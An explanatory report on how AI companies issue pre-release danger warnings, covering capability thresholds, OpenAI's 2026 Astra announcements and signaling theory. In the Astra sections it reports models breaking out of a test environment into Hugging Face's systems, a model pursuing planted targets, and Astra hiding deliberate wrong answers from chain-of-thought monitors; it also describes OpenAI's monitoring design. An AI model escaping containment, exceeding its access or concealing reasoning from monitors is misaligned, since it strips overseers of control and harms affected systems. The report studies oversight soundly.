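# Public warnings about unreleased AI models and the audiences they serve

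## Danger thresholds and warnings before release

A pre-release warning is a public statement that an AI model not yet on general release has, or may have, a dangerous capability. Usually the capability is breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, issued the best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026. Regulators, customers, investors, rival companies and the public all read these warnings, and each group can draw a different conclusion from the same sentence.

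Most of these warnings borrow their terms from a safety framework, a document in which a developer defines levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, in advance and commits to safeguards for each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the idea to its own work in 2023 and counts twelve developers with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised in that first version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such documents later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

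### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets danger thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For each area, OpenAI describes how severe harm could come about, where "severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold is an ability that would make this harm meaningfully more likely.

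OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, it picks in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. To measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software. Slower investigations by human experts or outside laboratories can follow. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

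The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Under the framework, it weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than relying on a single score. The group also assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership may reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

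OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. A model at the lower one, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the upper one, Critical, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet this standard. Models at either level can still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a model at Critical for cybersecurity, after the company had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. "Critical" in a warning therefore refers to what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control, while the danger added by releasing it depends on the safeguards.

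### High, Critical and their equivalents

For cybersecurity, High means that the model removes whatever now limits the number of attacks, because it can either run an operation from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations.

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It qualifies if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a goal.

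High and Critical differ partly in degree. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) includes in High models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. The first route to Critical requires a model to do this across "many" systems, at all severity levels and without human guidance. The framework doesn't quantify "many" or "reasonably" well defended, so two competent committees could disagree about the same results.

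The definitions may also change. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting it while models were already approaching or reaching that level.

Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no equivalent cyber level. The version effective from July 8, 2026, has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and automated research. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published under California's law, does cover cyber offense. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its 2025 version had one for help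 with high-impact cyberattacks. The word "Critical" in that term does not correspond to OpenAI's upper level.

### Four kinds of warning

The mildest warning is a forecast about future models. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. A "cannot rule out" statement is about a particular model and means that tests so far have not ruled out that it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made such a statement about Astra on August 7, 2026. A stronger warning is a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported for Astra on September 1. Finally, a company can withhold a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which it supplied only to selected partners for defensive security work.

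A company can withhold a model without finding that it crossed a danger threshold, and can release a model even after finding that it did. The distinction between a forecast and a finding is also sometimes unclear. Anthropic's threshold for automated research counts as met if, among other conditions, the company observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so a prediction can be enough. OpenAI describes a model it deployed in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, which is a decision about safeguards that the company can make while still unsure of the model's ability.

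### What "cannot rule out" means

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. It can be true of a harmless model that nobody has tested properly.

Suppose a company rules out a danger threshold only when it puts the chance that a model has crossed it below 1 percent, and that it puts this chance at 5 percent before any testing. At that point, "We cannot rule it out" is already true. The company then runs a test that detects 90 percent of models that have crossed the threshold and never gives a false alarm, and the model passes. The chance falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5 percent, so the company can rule the threshold out. If the test detected only half of such models, the same result would leave the chance at (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95), or about 2.6 percent, and the company could not rule the threshold out, even though the model is no more dangerous.

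OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for meeting legal requirements, acknowledges a further weakness in real tests. Some tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not show that it is above. A model that fails a simple hacking exercise is very unlikely to be capable of Critical-level attacks, while a model that passes easily might or might not be. As models improve, they pass more of the exercises, and the developer runs out of ways to rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's models went from 27 percent on one type of hacking exercise in August 2025 to 76 percent that November.

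In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the company's threshold for automated research. It added that it was becoming harder to be confident of this, and that the judgment relied on more subjective assessment than the company liked. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risks so that it would not depend on that judgment alone.

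OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* records that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. This caution is reasonable, but it means that outsiders who see added safeguards cannot infer that a model has the dangerous ability.

How informative a "cannot rule out" statement is depends on the evidence given with it. OpenAI gave some positive evidence for its August 2026 statement about Astra, citing expert assessments and strong performance in preliminary evaluations. But it published no scores, so readers could not tell how much the conclusion rested on Astra's performance and how much on the limits of the tests.

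Press coverage does not always distinguish between a model that may meet a danger threshold and one that has met it. On August 10, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that the model "may meet" the threshold. The next day, the headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) said models had reached it. OpenAI's finding two weeks later confirmed this, but nobody had announced such a finding on August 19. Similarly, "could reach" in OpenAI's December forecast became "likely pose" in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

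### What the frameworks require a company to announce

The frameworks call for safeguards much more than announcements. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to publishing its test results, its reasons for deploying and information about safeguards, but ties this commitment to "major deployments". For a Critical model still in development, it calls for protections, or a halt if those are lacking. Its transparency section does not require OpenAI to tell the public that an unreleased model may have reached that level. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI likewise publishes the details when a model launches.

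Anthropic's policy comes closer to requiring a warning. Besides publishing a general risk report every three to six months, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks well beyond those it has already analyzed publicly. Anthropic could therefore have to publish an analysis of a model that no outsider can use. But the rule covers only automated research and high-stakes misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A large gain in biological ability triggers a similar analysis only once Anthropic deploys the model publicly, and a large gain in cyber ability does not trigger one by itself.

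So the main cyber warnings went beyond what these documents required. The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done so too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes Anthropic's report on the model, where the company writes that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Laws can impose separate duties, but a confidential notice to an agency would satisfy some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have spoken later or to fewer people, so it is fair to ask what their choice of timing and audience achieved.

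### Function and motive

A warning's function, what it leads an audience to believe or do, is easily confused with its motive, the speaker's reason for giving it. In August 2026, OpenAI said its motive was transparency toward the public and the safety and security communities. Even if that was its only motive, an investor could have read the warning as news that OpenAI had an unusually capable product on the way. The warning would then have served as advertising without anyone at the company intending it.

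A company's motive for a warning also doesn't determine the warning's function. A company might issue a warning purely to impress customers, and a hospital's security team might still patch its systems sooner because of it. Outsiders can at least partly observe a warning's function by looking at who changed their behavior after it and how. Motives are harder to observe, and the researcher who wants a warning published may have different motives from the executive who approves it.

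The effect of a warning depends on who reads it. Government officials can ask to test the model before release, alert the operators of vulnerable networks, or start drafting rules. Security teams have a reason to fix old flaws faster and apply for early access. Customers and investors can treat the warning as evidence about the product when deciding how much to spend. Rival companies learn that a certain level of ability is within reach, and may speed up their work, tighten their safeguards, or issue their own warnings. Journalists and the wider public can credit the company for candor, or remember the warning when something goes wrong.

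### The main warnings since 2019

The earliest case predates the frameworks. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, when it had no threshold to measure the model against. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes that delay to general precaution, and Anthropic's decision on Mythos to a specific fear of a flood of zero-day attacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a borderline case. It came out with the model it concerned, but Anthropic had already prepared stricter safeguards because it expected its next models to be at growing risk of meeting the threshold.

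| Date | Announcement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back GPT-2 as a precaution; Mowshowitz now calls the model harmless | Decision to withhold |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the stricter safeguards | Precaution, announced at release |
| June 2025 | OpenAI warns that its models are approaching High in biology; ChatGPT Agent, rated High, follows in July, as Axios reported | Forecast |
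| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | Forecast |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Decision to withhold |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI reports that Astra may have Critical cyber capabilities | "Cannot rule out" |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI repeats that Astra "may meet" Critical and describes pauses in training | "Cannot rule out" |
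| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets Critical, two days before releasing it | Finding |

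## The Astra announcements of August and September 2026

OpenAI published four posts about Astra between August 7 and September 3, 2026. In those 27 days, the company went from suspecting that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity to releasing it. OpenAI ran most of the tests and chose when to publish the results, so outsiders' knowledge at each step depended largely on what the company disclosed.

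### Before the first warning

Astra was already publicly known by August 7. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to brief policymakers on the model. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that he was due to meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Astra's capabilities were his main topic with the White House and the administration. On August 1, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra was behind advances on ten open mathematical problems. Officials and the public therefore heard about the model's abilities before they heard that it might be dangerous.

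OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported.

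### August 7: the first warning

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of August 6, based on internal tests from "the past few days", and published it the next day. The company had rated its earlier models, including its previous flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The announcement came less than a day after the conclusion, so it is understandable that the post included no scores. But OpenAI published none on August 18 either, and the first scores appeared on September 1, 25 days after the warning.

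OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions by itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

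On the same day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and needed a little longer to do so safely, though he hoped not "too long". He added that keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was not a good strategy. Fiegerman (2026) quoted the message in the Bloomberg report *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Anyone who read both statements learned of a possible danger and a coming product within hours.

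### August 18: the slowdown

The second post described how OpenAI had changed the way it trains and tests models. It added no evidence about what Astra could do.

OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

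OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and the internal use of its best models. The new system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. If they detect something suspicious, other AI systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

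OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though it noted that the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights in training. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute on inference and monitored 60 of them, the monitoring would add about 12 units. Monitoring therefore accounts for less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute.

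OpenAI gave no figures for anything else. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or time it had lost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, gave outside experts' estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but that was for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. People outside the company could not work out the cost of the slowdown from these figures.

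The post also announced that OpenAI would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take account of the environments in which models operate. The break-in suggests why, since it happened during testing, before any question of release arose, and OpenAI later named misuse by people and a model's own unauthorized actions as the two routes to severe cyber harm.

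OpenAI did not change its definition of Critical before applying it to Astra; it used the same two-part test in September as on August 7. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assesses models for catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for each risk area reported to the company's head of safety.

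### Which pauses came from the break-in

According to OpenAI, the slowdown was only partly a Preparedness Framework response to a model approaching Critical.

| What OpenAI paused or delayed | Cause it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | From immediately after the break-in; OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared other work case by case |
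| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some training of Astra | The break-in and the Astra warning together (August 18); a pause "after" the break-in (September 1) | Two weeks |
| A large reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the Astra warning together (August 18); the need for a more secure training environment (September 1) | Until August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The possible Critical rating | From August 7; much of it was still on hold on August 18 |
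| Astra's release | The possible Critical rating and the work on safeguards | OpenAI gave no original release date |

The timing suggests that the possible Critical rating did not prompt the two-week pause. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, but on August 18 it described the pause as over. If it was over by then, it had begun no later than August 4, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. Dalton's remark at Black Hat fits this order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report released with the model, describes a similar order. OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing because of the break-in, then strengthened them further "soon after", when it determined that Astra might be Critical.

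OpenAI's public explanations differed on how much the break-in mattered. The company told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. On X, Altman attributed the training pause to "the new level of capabilities in front of us". However, OpenAI wrote in its August 26 findings on the break-in that the incident had reinforced the need for safeguards to keep ahead of risk, "including pacing capabilities when needed". These accounts can all be partly true, because the break-in exposed weak controls and a more capable model made those weaknesses more dangerous. Still, a pause prompted by an embarrassing security failure is weaker evidence that the framework restrains OpenAI than one prompted by a model approaching a threshold.

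The measures that OpenAI tied most clearly to the threshold were narrower. From August 7, it monitored all inference in which Astra used tools. It required such monitoring for other advanced models only during reinforcement learning and tests. It also applied the strictest security standard to work on Astra and delayed the model's release.

### September 1: the finding and the evidence

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and published the model's first results. In one, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the fix and a short description, and has to build a working attack.

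That score overstates what the test established. OpenAI explains in its system card that a model earns full marks on a flaw if any one of five attempts lets it run code of its choice. So Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not necessarily on every attempt. It may also have remembered some attacks from its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled another published flaw and used that to get in.

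Because of this problem, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, and used them in an attack. Astra is unlikely to have memorized these, so finding them is better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

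OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

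According to the system card, published two days later, Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours.

OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the first route to Critical, which requires zero-day attacks on "many" well-defended systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described in detail covered one browser and one operating system. In another internal test, with 22 targets modeled on software in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evidence shows a large jump in ability, but whether it meets the requirement of "many"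 systems is a matter of judgment.

OpenAI did not disclose the names of the products, their exact configurations or how the attacks worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. Withholding such details is normal when researchers report security flaws, but it meant that readers had to trust OpenAI's description of how well defended the targets were.

The post also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Part of the gap may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI's system card used jailbreak prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, since separate monitors can block an answer when the model does not refuse.

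OpenAI also tested for the kind of behavior behind the break-in. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

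### September 3: release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program for cyber defense. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

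OpenAI's release documents contained one piece of bad news that the September 1 post had left out, which was that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and less likely to put incriminating information there. In one test, OpenAI told the models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's.

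This weakness affects one of the safeguards OpenAI described in its August warning, monitors that read Astra's chain of thought. It appeared mainly when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitor, and in some other tests a monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught everything. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. But someone who had read only the first three posts would have had too favorable a view of that safeguard.

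Some of the reasoning behind the release remains private. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used in making its recommendation. The summary includes the conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient but omits details that might help attackers.

### Who heard, and in what order

The administration had the earliest known preview of Astra, in late July. It is less clear when the administration learned about the possible Critical rating. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", but did not say when. The comment appeared in Axios's August 7 exclusive, so the administration knew by the time the story included it. Axios reported that OpenAI told the outlet "first", which probably means before other news outlets and does not settle whether Axios or the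 White House heard earlier.

Journalists also got special access at every later step. OpenAI briefed reporters before the August 18 post, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. It briefed them again on September 1 but declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A third briefing accompanied the release. These briefings gave OpenAI a chance to explain technical findings and to influence the first reports most people would read.

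The government tested Astra between the warning and the release, or at least finished testing it before the release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra under a voluntary process, which can give officials up to 30 days of access to a model. The White House does not plan to publish the rules of that process. The public therefore learned that officials had reviewed Astra, but not what they tested or concluded.

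The makers of the affected software needed the most specific information. On September 1, OpenAI was still reporting the two V8 zero-days to V8's maintainers. It had reported the flaws found in the expert tests by the time it published the system card.

### The August 7 post, statement by statement

OpenAI addressed the first warning to the public and to safety and security specialists, but other groups could also act on it. The table lists the main statements in OpenAI's post in order. The second and third columns are inferences about who could use each statement, not descriptions of what OpenAI intended.

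| Statement | Who can act on it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tests show significant advances in coding and cybersecurity | Customers, investors, rivals | Wait for Astra before signing with another supplier; raise forecasts of OpenAI's sales; speed up a competing model |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability | Governments, security teams, rivals, investors | Ask to test the model; fix known flaws sooner; retest their own models; treat the warning as a sign of a strong product |
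| OpenAI is sharing this to be transparent | Journalists, the public | Give the company credit for candor; ask for the missing scores |
| OpenAI wrote its framework before models reached this level | Lawmakers, regulators | Compare OpenAI's conduct with its commitments; decide whether voluntary rules are enough |
| Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at High | Customers, rivals | Estimate how large an advance Astra is |
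| Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in | Journalists, regulators, Hugging Face | Treat the two matters separately; ask for evidence |
| OpenAI is pausing Astra work that does not meet stricter controls | Regulators, rivals, investors | Judge whether to intervene; use the delay to catch up; move expected revenue to a later date |
| Monitors check Astra's reasoning whenever it works as an agent | Safety researchers | Ask how often the monitors fail |
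| Government agencies and selected safety organizations will test Astra | Those agencies and organizations | Set aside staff and computing; negotiate access |
| OpenAI will recommend security controls to its testing partners | Outside testing firms | Secure their own systems before running dangerous tests |
| Models like Astra should help defenders and reach broad use | Security teams, customers, investors | Seek early access; plan budgets; expect a delayed release rather than a cancellation |

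The "cannot rule out" statement reaches the widest audience, since OpenAI could not publicly warn governments without also telling investors about a possible advance. The pause can similarly reassure regulators that OpenAI is being careful and show rivals that they have some time to catch up, while suggesting to both that the model is unusually capable.

A few statements were of practical use to a much smaller audience. OpenAI could have privately sent its testing partners their security recommendations and arranged the government tests. Publishing these plans made little difference to the testers, but it let everyone else know that OpenAI had promised outside scrutiny and allowed them to check later whether it kept that promise.

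The post gave defenders less help than its subject might suggest, because it named no vulnerable product and described no particular attack. A bank's security team could not fix any flaw on August 7 that it couldn't have fixed the day before. The post did give the team a reason to hurry, and perhaps an argument for a larger budget.

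## When a warning from an interested company is informative

OpenAI's first warning about Astra included no test scores, and the company hoped to sell the model soon. Since the 1970s, economists have studied speakers in this position, usually job applicants, firms and politicians. They found that people with something to gain can be believable under certain conditions, which have little to do with whether they are sincere.

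### How far a warning should move a reader

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 0.3. The regulator expects companies to warn 90 percent of the time when a model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after a warning:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

In a hundred such cases, companies would issue 27 warnings about dangerous models and 14 about harmless ones. If they instead warned 90 percent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous, they would issue 27 warnings about dangerous models and 63 about harmless ones. The chance of danger after a warning would then be 27/90, or 0.3, the same as before the warning. The regulator would learn nothing from the warning, even though companies would warn about dangerous models as often as in the first scenario.

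The rate of false alarms also determines how informative silence is. In the first case, only 3 of the 59 silent companies have a dangerous model, so silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.05. In the second case, the chance stays at 0.3.

A company with weak tests may raise a false alarm honestly, because it cannot rule out danger in a harmless model. There have been only a handful of prominent warnings since 2019, too few to estimate with much confidence how often companies warn about dangerous models or about harmless ones. Outsiders therefore have to reason from incentives and ask what would stop a company with a harmless model from issuing the same warning.

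### When words alone are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it or hold the speaker to it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job applicant named Sally to show that such statements can still be believable. If Sally has high ability, she will enjoy a demanding job and be bored by an easy one, whereas if she has low ability, the demanding job will make her miserable. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

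Most speakers fall between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver understands the sender's incentives and discounts the message accordingly. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by behaving differently, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, never the exact value.

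To see why, suppose a model's ability lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. The company wants buyers to overestimate the ability by 0.1, but no more, because disappointed customers would leave. If it announced a precise number, it would add 0.1 to the true value. Buyers would learn to subtract 0.1, so the company would add 0.2, and buyers could never rely on a precise number to work out the model's ability.

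Two broad grades can keep their meaning even when a company wants buyers to overestimate its model. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 1, "ordinary" means anything below 0.3, and "strong" means anything above it. Buyers who hear "ordinary" estimate the ability at 0.15, the middle of that range, and buyers who hear "strong" estimate it at 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the company truthfully says "ordinary". Only a company at exactly 0.3 is indifferent, because the estimate it wants, 0.4, is halfway between the two.

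In this example, up to seven grades would work if the company wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01, but none would if it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, and buyers would then ignore whatever it said. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

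An AI company's warning can be believable when it gives a broad risk level such as High, even if a precise risk estimate from the same company would not be. If the company's incentive to exaggerate is too strong, no wording can make its warning believable.

An audience can also ignore all cheap talk. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully, so the audience is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium and show that one always exists. They think it is unlikely when the speaker plainly has no reason to lie. But a public that regards every AI warning as marketing may be close to this equilibrium, and would then ignore a true warning too. However, Farrell and Rabin also point to bargaining experiments in which people communicated better than the theory allows, and suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

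### One statement, rewarded and punished at once

People often trust an admission that hurts the speaker. When a carmaker announces that its brakes are faulty, regulators and customers both react badly, so there is little reason to suspect the carmaker of making it up. An AI company's warning, by contrast, can hurt the company with one audience and help it with another. If the company says its model can break into well-defended software, a regulator may see a danger and restrict the model, while a buyer may see a powerful product and pay more for it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers can show good intentions, lists this among the basic problems of signaling, since one signal can mean different things depending on perspective.

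*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the simplest model of the situation. A speaker knows which of two states is true and makes a claim to two audiences. They cannot verify the claim, and making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Each audience then chooses an action, and its best choice depends on which state is true. The model leaves out reputation.

In the AI case, the two states are "dangerous" and "harmless", and the audiences are buyers and regulators. For simplicity, a dangerous model is also highly capable. Let v1 be what the company gains if buyers believe the truth rather than the opposite when the model is dangerous, and v2 the same gain when it is harmless. Let w1 and w2 be the corresponding gains with regulators. A company speaking privately to buyers will be honest only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative, and one speaking privately to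 regulators only if neither w1 nor w2 is. A company speaking publicly cares about its total gain from both audiences, so it will be honest only if neither v1 + w1 nor v2 + w2 is negative.

A company that always wants to impress buyers and reassure regulators might have v1 = 6 and v2 = −3 for buyers, and w1 = −4 and w2 = 5 for regulators. Neither audience could trust it in private. In public, v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 both equal 2, so the company tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a bond-rating agency to think it is rich and a labor union to think it is poor.

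The result depends on how strongly regulators respond.

| Regulators' response | Gain from honesty if dangerous | Gain from honesty if harmless | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 6 − 2 = 4 | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 | Warns in both cases |
| As above | 6 − 4 = 2 | −3 + 5 = 2 | Warns only if the model is dangerous |
| Twice as strong | 6 − 8 = −2 | −3 + 10 = 7 | Never warns |

Warnings are informative only when regulators respond neither too weakly nor too harshly. If the response is too weak, every company warns because the commercial rewards outweigh the regulatory consequences, and if it is too harsh, even a company with a dangerous model keeps quiet.

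Even this middle range exists only because the company's payoffs in the example depend on whether the warning is true. A true warning gains the company 6 from buyers and a false one only 3, perhaps because customers try the product and cancel. A true warning loses it 4 with regulators and a false one 5, perhaps because a harmless model would not otherwise have needed the extra safeguards. If both audiences reacted only to the words, a warning would have the same net value whether true or false, so the company would always warn or never warn, unless the two reactions exactly offset each other.

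A second audience can also make a company dishonest when it would otherwise tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose a company gains from telling government testers the truth in private because they help it find flaws, with w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, while buyers' reactions are unchanged. If the model is harmless, public honesty is worth −3 with buyers and 1 with testers, a total of −2, so the company would exaggerate in a public statement although it would be honest with the testers in private. If honesty with the testers about a harmless model were worth 4 instead of 1, the total would be 1. Buyers could then believe a public statement, even though they could not have trusted the same words in a sales meeting, because the company's relationship with the testers would discipline what it told buyers.

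Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, since two gains cannot add up to a loss. But a speaker who is honest with both together may not be honest with each separately, as the bond-rating example shows. Whether the administration's private briefings on Astra were more or less candid than OpenAI's public posts therefore depends on how much OpenAI stood to gain or lose with officials compared with everyone else.

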